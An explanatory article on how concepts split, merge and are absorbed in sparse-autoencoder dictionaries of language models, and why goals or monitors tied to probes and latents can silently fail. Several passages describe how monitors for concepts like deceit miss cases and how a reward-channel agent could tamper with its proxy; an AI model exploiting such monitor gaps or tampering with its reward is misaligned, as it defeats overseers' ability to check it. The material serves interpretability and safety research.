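# How concepts split, merge and drift inside trained neural networks, and what this implies for goals tied to them

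## Goals, concepts and how concepts are read from a network

A neural network is a program that does arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Eventually a language model can continue a text, and an image classifier can name the animal in a photograph. During training, the network also starts to respond in regular ways to colours, weekdays, French verbs or insults, though its programmers specified none of these. Researchers call such regularities the network's concepts. The full set of concepts a system uses to model the world is its *ontology*.

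People state goals in terms of concepts. "Keep the patients healthy" has a definite meaning only for a system that can tell patients from everything else and healthy patients from sick ones. These concepts can change when the system learns more, its developer trains it further, or a newer model replaces it. A goal stated in the old concepts may then be ambiguous or meaningless in the new ones. A change in the concepts is called an *ontology shift*, and it worries researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend.

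### A goal that outlives its concepts

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem for an idealised agent. The agent has a model of its environment, or ontology, which consists of a set of possible states and rules for which state follows which. It also has a utility function, which gives every state a number, higher for better. A programmer can write the utility function by hand only if he understands the states, which he will if he designed the model but may well not if the agent learned it. An agent that could never improve on its first model would be rather limited, so de Blanc lets it upgrade, which causes what he called an ontological crisis. The programmer wrote $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, a function from states of the old ontology $O_0$ to real numbers, but the agent now uses a new ontology $O_1$, and $U$ is undefined on the states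 of $O_1$. The agent cannot rank its options until somebody repairs this.

His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent knows classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so it can compute its utility from the atoms' positions and speeds. Then it switches to quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects there, and the new model may not refer to them at all, so the old formula needs inputs that no longer exist. Physicists can define temperature in quantum terms, but the agent's old goal contains no instructions for doing so.

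De Blanc also gives a milder case, in which the goal becomes ambiguous. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function $U$ assigns 1 to the rightmost square and 0 to the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Most people would send it to the fifth, though De Blanc allows that someone might conceivably prefer the fourth. $U$ doesn't determine which is correct, but under his proposed remedy, a map from the new states back to the old ones, the agent goes to the fifth.

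One could try to avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximises the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, and his objection seems right. People who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward is only a proxy for that, and tampering with the proxy may be easier for the agent than doing the job.

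In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a system whose programmers write its goal before its concepts exist. He noted that programming languages have no primitive term for happiness, and that a young system may be unable to "even represent any humanly meaningful value" (quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20*).

De Blanc's agent stores its model and its utility function separately, and a programmer can inspect both. A trained network has no such separate parts. Whatever concepts and goals it has are spread through its weights, so researchers must find a concept before they can tell what happened to it.

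### Activations, directions and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that each layer then changes. The list at a given layer for a given input is called an *activation*. In GPT-2 Small, an old, small model that interpretability researchers still use, an activation has 768 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a 768-dimensional space.

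*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which ended researchers' earlier hope that each neuron would stand for one concept. Directions in activation space have matched individual concepts better. A *concept direction* is a direction along which the presence of a concept varies, so that the further an activation reaches along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

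In a two-dimensional toy example, the first axis measures how blue a thing is, the second measures how square it is, and the network's activation on a picture of a blue square is $x = (3, 2)$. In real networks, concept directions seldom line up with the axes, and they often overlap. Some concepts also need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and others that when a group of dictionary entries reconstructs GPT-2's activations for the names of weekdays, the reconstructed activations form a cycle, which needs at least two dimensions.

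A *probe* is the simplest tool for finding a direction. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits on labelled examples. To build one for "blue", she collects inputs with blue things and inputs without, records the activation on each, and adjusts a vector $w$ and a number $b$ until

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out near 1 on the blue inputs and near 0 on the rest. (The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) Say the fit ends at $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$. On the blue square the sum is $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 2 - 1 = 2$, and $p$ is about 0.88, so the probe classes the picture as blue. The vector $w$ is its estimate of the concept direction. The method reaches well beyond toys: Gurnee and Tegmark, in work that Leask and colleagues cite, used linear probes to predict geographical and temporal information from language models' activations.

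Probes have two well-known weaknesses. They can find only concepts that someone has labeled, and a good score shows that the information is available at that layer, not whether the network uses it. To test for use, researchers push the activation along $w$, a technique called steering, and check whether the output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation of the network being studied as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a *latent*, has its own direction and its own level of activity on each input.

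Let an activation $x$ have $n$ numbers and let the dictionary have $m$ latents, usually many more than $n$. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each in proportion to its activity:

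$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' activities multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. This penalty discourages having many latents active at once.

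An SAE with three latents can encode the earlier blue square, $x = (3, 2)$. The latents' directions are $(1, 0)$ for blue, $(0, 1)$ for square and $(-1, 0)$ for red, which is opposite to blue in this toy example. The encoder uses the same three vectors, with a bias of $-0.5$ on each latent, and the decoder's bias is zero. The encoder computes $2.5$ for blue, $1.5$ for square and $-3.5$ for red, and ReLU turns the $-3.5$ into 0, so red is off. The decoder returns $\hat{x} = (2.5, 1.5)$, which is 0.5 too low on each axis, so the reconstruction error is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $2.5 + 1.5 = 4$ and the loss is 4.5.

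Without the biases, the SAE could rebuild $x$ perfectly and the error would be 0, but the activities would be 3 and 2, so the penalty and the loss would both be 5, higher than with the biases. The biases lower the loss by making both activities slightly too small. Leask and colleagues list this shrinkage among the known faults of the design. They also point out that doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activity halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers close this loophole by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. A later variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each input.

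The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small has 98,304 latents, of which about 44 are active on an average input. SAE training doesn't label the latents, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which a latent is active and proposes a name for it.

A latent is part of the SAE, whereas a *feature*, in the strict sense, is a property of the input that the network itself represents. Labelling a latent "blue" is therefore a hypothesis that the network has such a feature, and it can be wrong. The hypothesis also depends on choices unrelated to the network, above all the size of the SAE's dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which is called feature splitting.

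### Three ways to tie a goal to a concept

The network may have a goal of its own that uses the concept. Suppose training has produced a system that in some sense wants its users to be satisfied, and that tracks satisfaction with an internal concept. Nobody specified this goal, and it may not match what the trainers intended. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that training hard on an exact objective does not place a representation of that objective inside the system. His evidence is human evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who do not explicitly pursue it. That is a single case, as he grants, and readers differ on how well it applies to gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks by making small changes to their weights. If the concept later changes, the goal may change with it, since the same weights serve both. Or the goal may depend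 on some part of the concept that further training leaves behind. A probe can establish that the network represents satisfaction, but only an intervention can show whether a goal uses that representation, because that is a question about behaviour.

An outsider may instead attach a goal through a *pointer*, which is whatever ties the goal to the concept inside the network, such as a probe, a direction or a latent. A developer might reward a model whenever a probe for honesty gives a high score, or shut it down whenever a latent for deceit becomes active. Motivational scaffolding, a scheme in Bostrom's book, would need something similar. As *Superintelligence 20* summarises it, the machine starts with provisional values, learns about the world, and has those values swapped for the intended ones once its concepts are sophisticated enough to express them. Somebody must then know where the right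 concept is. Any pointer has the weakness that it is a fixed set of numbers, while the network may keep learning.

Lastly, someone may carry the goal over to another network. Developers often replace their models, and a company with a well-tested honesty probe would like to keep it. The company cannot just copy the probe's vector, because a second network trained from scratch need not use the same axes, and its activations may have a different number of dimensions. The company needs a correspondence between the concepts of the two networks, and there may not be a good one. Of the three situations, this is the closest to de Blanc's, because both involve an old ontology, a new one, and a goal defined only on the old one.

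The same change in a concept can break one of these ties and leave another intact, so knowing only that the concept changed is not enough to tell what happens to a goal.

### Three questions to put to every case

A concept can disappear from a readout of a network because the instrument changed, even if the network did not. Suppose a researcher fits a new dictionary, ten times larger, to a network whose weights she has not touched, and the latent for "blue" is gone. The network's ontology has not shifted, and any goal the network itself holds is unaffected. But if an outsider had tied a goal to the missing latent and planned to use the new dictionary, his goal would no longer refer to anything in it.

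*Does the old concept survive as a union, region or subspace of the new ones?* A graduate student's worry about terminology is useful here.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that keeping goals attached to changing ontologies is many problems of unequal difficulty rather than one, and that a wide category of them concerns granularity, the level of detail in the model. Making diamond is a goal that alignment researchers like because it is precise. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. If the agent later learns to tell carbon-12 from carbon-13 and carbon-14, its old concept of carbon is the union of the new ones, and the goal is easy to repair. An old concept may also survive as a region, as "hot" covers a range of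 the temperature scale, or as a subspace, a set of directions that together represent what one direction used to. In all these cases the goal can be rebuilt from the new concepts. If the new concepts cut across the old one, no combination of them reproduces it exactly, and somebody has to decide what the goal should now mean.

*Would the old pointer still pick out the same cases?* This question can have a different answer from the previous one, as the toy network shows. Suppose further training swaps the network's axes, so that the first now represents squareness and the second blueness. Both concepts are intact, but the old probe still uses the first axis. A blue circle moves from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$, and the probe's $p$ drops from 0.88 to 0.27. A square with no blue in it moves from $(0, 2)$ to $(2, 0)$, and its $p$ rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The probe now detects squareness instead of blueness,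 so anyone who rewards the network for a high score is now rewarding squares.

This is the easiest of the three questions to test, since a researcher can run the old pointer on fresh labelled cases and count the disagreements. But a low count can make the pointer look more reliable than it is. Yudkowsky observes in *AGI Ruin* that nothing in reality corrects a goal that fits the tested cases but fails on a wider range. A few errors hardly matter for a monitor that only reports averages, but they matter much more if a capable system is searching for whatever raises the score.

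Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will share human concepts as they become more capable. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world favours certain summaries of its details, so capable systems with very different designs will converge on roughly the concepts that people use. The opposing view is that concepts will grow more alien with capability. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth (2024) says his best guess is that Yudkowsky expects something like this, at least for the concepts that matter most. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position in between. It compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which result from similar pressures, and holds that a change of architecture or training could undo the similarity.

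## Feature splitting as sparse dictionaries grow

Feature splitting is a good first case because the network does not change. Researchers fit sparse autoencoders of different sizes to the same layer of one frozen network, so any difference in the results comes from the dictionaries.

### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a deliberately tiny language model with a single layer. They fitted dictionaries of many sizes, including 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, to the activations of a block of 512 neurons in the model.

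The team's main example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an email attachment, as a string of mostly letters and digits. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a single latent was active on seemingly every piece of base64. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together covered about the same text, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The team did not understand the third until they decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text in ASCII, the standard character code for English. The top examples for the other two latents did not contain such text. Nobody had thought to look for a detector of encoded ASCII, so nobody would have labelled examples and fitted a probe for it.

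In a one-layer model, researchers can check fairly easily whether the network uses such distinctions, because a latent's direction affects the next-token prediction almost directly. The digit latent gives less weight to digits as the next token than the letter latent does. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit suggests that the next token is not a digit.

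In the smallest of the three dictionaries, one latent is active on the word "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has versions for separate fields. The machine-learning version raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", the algebra version "quotient" and "subgroup", and the version for gravitation and field theory "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The network makes these distinctions whatever the dictionary's size, but the smallest dictionary combines them in one latent.

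Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser version of it. If they are right, splitting is fairly harmless to a goal, because the old concept would be the union of the new ones, as carbon is the union of its isotopes. But when they linked similar latents in successive dictionaries, the links formed something more complicated than a tree, because latents merged as well as split.

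Some splits also make no sense to a human reader. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes one that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. The network had to track a two-valued fact about a name's position in a sentence, and the dictionary spread this fact over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. The review found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the network. They may, but it seems at least as likely that the network has one two-valued feature and the dictionary split it. The training objective alone can reward such splits, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies".

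It is easier to study whether splitting ever stops when the training task limits how many meaningful features there can be. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks, with 64 hidden neurons, trained on an artificial task of this kind. The dictionaries ranged from half to sixteen times the size of the hidden layer. The number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew if the sparsity penalty was adequate, but kept climbing at every size tested if it was weak. So an ideal set of features may well exist, but a dictionary can still exceed it if the researcher sets the penalty too low. Nobody knows where the limit is for a real language model, or whether there is one.

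### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model might be a special case, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in March of that year. They fitted three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, to the activations at the model's middle layer. The model's weights, those of the version then in production, stayed the same throughout.

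The smallest dictionary had a latent for San Francisco, which split into two more specific latents in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a nearby group of latents for earthquakes. Even the closest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed unrelated to these, so the earthquake latents were new to the dictionary rather than split from a broader concept.

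Later papers cite this study for its finding that some chemical elements had latents only in the larger dictionaries. The study also found a more general rule across elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept has its own latent depends closely on how often its name occurs in the training text. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one and rare elements did not, though larger dictionaries included latents for less common elements than smaller ones did.

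Many latents in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

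The absence of a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They point out that several latents together can refer to a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state, both active at once, would be enough to specify New York City.

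The text used to train the dictionaries closely resembled the text used to train Sonnet, so the study provides no way to separate concepts that are rare in one from concepts that are rare in the other. Sonnet may have no feature for an element that almost never appeared in its training text. The borough results suggest that the dictionary accounts for at least part of the gap.

Anyone who wants to attach a goal to a latent may find no latent for the concept they need, because some of the things most worth monitoring are rare in ordinary text. A developer might search all 34 million latents for one obscure poison, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the model has no concept of it.

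### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues devised a method called SAE stitching to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new information and how much is information from a smaller one in finer detail. They applied it to eight dictionaries fitted to the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

A sparse autoencoder's output is a sum over its latents, so a researcher can add the contribution of one latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller dictionary's output. A drop in reconstruction error means the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means the smaller dictionary already had that information and the sum now counts it twice.

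The blue square from the earlier toy example, $x = (3, 2)$, shows both outcomes. Ignoring biases, a dictionary with a single latent, for blue, rebuilds the activation as $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of $2^2 = 4$. Adding a latent for square gives $(3, 2)$ and an error of 0. Adding a second latent for blue instead gives $(6, 0)$ and an error of $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$.

Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by a shortcut, the cosine similarity between decoder directions. This is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. For each direction $d_i$ in the larger dictionary, they looked for the closest direction $e_j$ in the smaller one:

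$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

A latent with $s_i$ below 0.7 counts as *novel*, and one above 0.7 as a *reconstruction latent*. This threshold is close to the cosine of 45 degrees, the angle at which a direction's components parallel and perpendicular to another are equal. Bussmann and Leask say in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the method, that they chose the threshold somewhat arbitrarily. When the larger group repeated the work on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a threshold of 0.4 fitted better.

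Bussmann and Leask also give the full count for the smallest pair of dictionaries. They inserted each of the 1,536 latents of the larger one, by itself, into the dictionary with 768:

| Type of latent | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine at most 0.7) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

For this pair, 43% of the latents in the larger dictionary are novel. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary, which is for words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine of only 0.35 with it. On text that activates the "make sure" latent, error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its overall error by almost 10%.

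Other accounts put the novel share at about a third. Bussmann and Leask themselves open with figures of 35% novel and 65% similar, but don't say which two dictionaries they compared. The figures need not conflict, because the share depends on which dictionaries are compared and where the threshold is set. Growth in dictionary size also doesn't account for the whole novel share. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size and found a close match for 94% of the latents, so about 6% would count as novel without any growth.

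The table also shows that the threshold is rough. It matches the insertion test for 1,226 of the 1,536 latents, or 80%. In 281 of the 310 mismatches, the latent lowered the error even though it had a close relative in the smaller dictionary. Going by the error alone, 909 latents, or 59%, added something, so the threshold's figure of 43% looks, if anything, too low for this pair.

Most reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents rather than be added alongside them, for the same reason the second blue latent did. Leask and colleagues linked each latent in the smaller dictionary to every latent in the larger one whose cosine similarity with it exceeded 0.7. These links form families of related latents. A swap replaces a family's members from the smaller dictionary with its members from the larger one. Most individual swaps raised the error, but nearly all reduced the number of latents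 active at once. By adding novel latents first and then swapping families, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 1,536, and by further doublings to 12,288, with the error falling on average along the way. The new members of a family thus carry much the same information as the old ones, with fewer latents active at once.

Bussmann and Leask also used the method to combine dictionaries while leaving out near-duplicates. Starting with the smallest dictionary, they went through the larger ones in order and added only latents that had no close relative in the collection so far. The seven dictionaries with up to 49,152 latents contain 97,536 in total. About 40,000 were added to the collection, and the rest, more than half of the total, were near-duplicates. After some retraining, the collection reconstructed GPT-2's activations more accurately than the single dictionary with 98,304 latents.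 However, the comparison favors the collection, because such collections have far more latents active on each input, which makes accurate reconstruction easier.

GPT-2's weights were fixed, so at least for the smallest pair of dictionaries, whatever a novel latent such as "make sure" adds was present in the activations before anyone fitted the larger dictionary. A developer who fitted the small dictionary in January and the larger one in June might mistakenly report that the model had acquired new concepts in the spring, when only the dictionary had changed.

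### Six latents become nine

Some latents in the swap families had several close relatives in the smaller dictionary. Splitting cannot explain this, because a latent that split off from a broader one should have only one. Leask and colleagues interpret these latents as compositions, which combine concepts that had their own latents in the smaller dictionary.

They illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), each with its own direction. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so any coloured shape activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the latent for blue squares.

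Training favours the nine-latent dictionary because its sparsity penalty is lower. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs this activation with two activities of 1, so with $\lambda = 1$ the sparsity penalty is 2. In the nine-latent dictionary, the direction for blue squares lies halfway between blue and square. Since it must also have length 1, it needs an activity of $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct the same activation, and the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the nine-latent one has the lower loss, even though it contains no extra information.

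A growing dictionary has many ways to split features, because attribute values can form far more combinations than there are individual values. With $k$ attributes that can each take $v$ values, a dictionary needs $k \times v$ basic latents to cover each value separately, or $v^k$ latents to cover every combination. Four attributes with ten values each would need 40 basic latents or 10,000 combined ones.

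A finer dictionary is not necessarily more basic. In this example the network still represents blue with one direction, but the larger dictionary has no latent for it. A researcher who had only the larger dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network's basic concepts are blue squares and red circles, and that it has no general concept of colour.

Composition can also inflate the count of novel latents. The latent for blue squares has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, with the old latent for blue. This is just over the threshold, so it counts as a reconstruction latent with two relatives, like those in the swap families. But a latent that combined three directions equally, say for large blue squares, would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with each of them. The threshold would class it as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had all three parts. The insertion test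 would reveal the mistake because the error would rise. For the smallest pair, only 29 of the 657 novel latents failed in this way. For larger dictionaries, a novel share based on the threshold alone is less reliable.

### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composition in GPT-2 itself by fitting a second sparse autoencoder, called a *meta-SAE*, to the decoder directions of an ordinary one. The meta-SAE learns to rewrite each direction as a sum of a few entries from its own, smaller dictionary. They started from the dictionary with 49,152 latents, each of which has one decoder direction. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them for each direction.

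One of the 49,152 latents activates on references to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents cover science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and, less predictably, Californian cities. These lists mix meaning with spelling, as one might expect from a network trained only to predict text.

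The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. That is a lot for a dictionary about one twentieth the size of the one it describes, since unrelated directions should compress poorly. The other 45% is unexplained. The Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein, beyond "scientist" and "German", or the meta-SAE may have been too small to capture the rest.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the decompositions make sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly lenient because the four wrong options were random latents, so the model only had to distinguish Einstein, for example, from four unrelated things. GPT-4o-mini had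 also written the meta-latent descriptions from descriptions of the latents on which they are active, which could include the correct latent. The result therefore supports little more than the claim that the meta-latents are broadly the right parts.

Comparing the meta-latents with the latents of smaller dictionaries gives stronger evidence. Many meta-latents have close counterparts in an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries, fitted directly to GPT-2's activations. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with those of their nearest counterparts and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. The broad concepts of a small dictionary are therefore still present in a much larger one, as components of its narrower latents.

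The meta-latents may not be the network's own basic units. They also come from a sparse dictionary, so they could be an artefact of its objective in the same way. Leask and colleagues don't claim that the meta-latents are basic units. They conclude that no single dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of basic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose whichever suits the task. Their evidence comes from two small language models, and none of their dictionaries was close in size to those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

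### Moving a pointer to a larger dictionary

A reader of Bussmann and Leask's account asked whether the narrower latents from a split concept are alternatives, with one active at a time, or whether they mix freely and together span a space, as red, green and blue light span a space of colours. The reader suggested testing this on the days of the week, which Bussmann and Leask had already examined. The dictionary with 768 latents has one latent for weekdays, and the dictionary with 49,152 has latents for single days. The direction of the weekday latent is close to the average of the single-day directions. But the larger dictionary also has latents that are active on several of the days, so the weekday concept has not divided neatly into seven.

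Suppose someone ties a monitor to the weekday latent. Because the network is frozen, the monitor keeps working as long as it uses the old latent's parameters. But no single latent in the new dictionary covers every day. If the owner moves the monitor to the closest match, and that is the latent for Monday, it misses the other six days. Tracking the whole family works better, as does averaging the directions for the single days, which nearly restores the monitor's original performance. This is easy for weekdays because all seven are known and named. Nobody has such a list for a concept like deceit, so if a monitor tracks nine of its ten latents, the owner can't tell that one is missing.

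He also can't assume that a larger dictionary will contain a better latent. Leask and colleagues tried to predict known properties of a text, such as its language or whether an Amazon review was favourable, from the activity of one latent at a time. They tested dictionaries of every size on eight datasets. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size, and the pattern differed between datasets.

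## Why sparse dictionaries split and absorb general features

A general latent can stay in the dictionary with the same name and best examples, but stop responding to some of the cases it should cover because narrower latents respond to them instead. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. It is much easier to overlook than a complete split, in which the general latent disappears from the dictionary.

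### A latent for S that ignores "short"

Checking whether a latent misses cases requires a concept whose correct label is known for every input. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They fitted a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

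No dictionary did as well as the probes. The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active on an input. With a low L0, the letter latents gave few false alarms but missed many words, and with a high L0 it was the other way round. The best L0 also differed from letter to letter, so no single value fixed the problem.

In one of the smaller dictionaries, fitted at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It does this fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) However, it does not activate on "short", a word the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as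 latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the activation.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the network uses the S component of latent 1085. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect smaller than 0.5. When they removed the S component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the network represents the fact that "short" starts with S along much the same direction as for other words, but the dictionary stores that fact in a different latent.

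Ordinary splitting does less damage than absorption. One dictionary at layer 0 had separate latents for capital and lowercase L, and a classifier that used both did much better than one that used either alone. Finding both latents therefore recovers most of the concept. Absorption scatters the missing pieces across latents for individual words, and nothing about the main latent shows which ones.

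To measure how common this is, the team collected the words that the probe got right but every latent for the letter missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a far larger effect on the spelling than any other. The absorption rate, which is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe got right, rose with the dictionary's width and sparsity. The team found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some of their own for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out words that several latents absorb together and words on which the main latent is only weakly active.

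*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a wide dictionary with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active on an average input. The score comes from *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), SAEBench's absorption score is a variation on the original metric, so 0.49 is only roughly comparable with the first study's rates. Even so, a letter detector works poorly if it loses anything like half its words to other latents.

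### Why silence costs less

The sparsity penalty explains the hole. Let "starts with S" be the direction $(1, 0)$ and "short" the direction $(0, 1)$. In terms of these two concepts, the activation is $(1, 0)$ for most S words and $(1, 1)$ for "short". As in the coloured-shapes example, reconstructing $(1, 1)$ with one latent per concept gives a sparsity penalty of 2.

If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild $(1, 1)$ on its own for about 1.41. For this to work, the general latent must be off on "short" and on for other S words. The encoder vector $(1, -1)$ does exactly that:

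$$(1, -1) \cdot (1, 0) = 1, \qquad (1, -1) \cdot (1, 1) = 0$$

Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, and the one with the hole has the lower loss.

The coloured-shapes dictionary needed more latents to make this saving, but here two are enough before and after, because "short" never occurs without its S. If it did, the dictionary would have to rebuild $(0, 1)$ from $(1, 0)$ and the halfway direction, which would require a latent to have negative activity, and latents can't.

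Training doesn't need to find this solution in one jump. Suppose the second latent tilts only slightly toward the first, so that it points along $(\delta, 1)$ for some small $\delta$. The general latent can then drop to $1 - \delta$ on "short", and the total cost is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

At $\delta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 1.905, which is below 2, and it keeps falling until $\delta$ reaches 1, where the general latent is off. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result without requiring directions to have length 1. Their penalty is $2 - \delta$, so full absorption reduces it to 1.

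Complete splitting is the end point of absorption, because if every S word had its own latent, the general latent would never be active and would drop out of the dictionary.

The team also trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial activations built from four known features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The team then changed only this, making the second feature occur only when the first did. As a result, the first latent did not activate when the second feature was present, while the latents for the other two features were unaffected. A similar test with a TopK-style autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, gave the same pattern.

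Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly between inputs, its latent activated at 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. If the general feature then weakened to 0.75, the latent did not activate at all. Absorption also occurred without perfect nesting. When the specific feature occurred by itself 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 when both features were present. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.8 would miss the general feature in all three cases where both were present.

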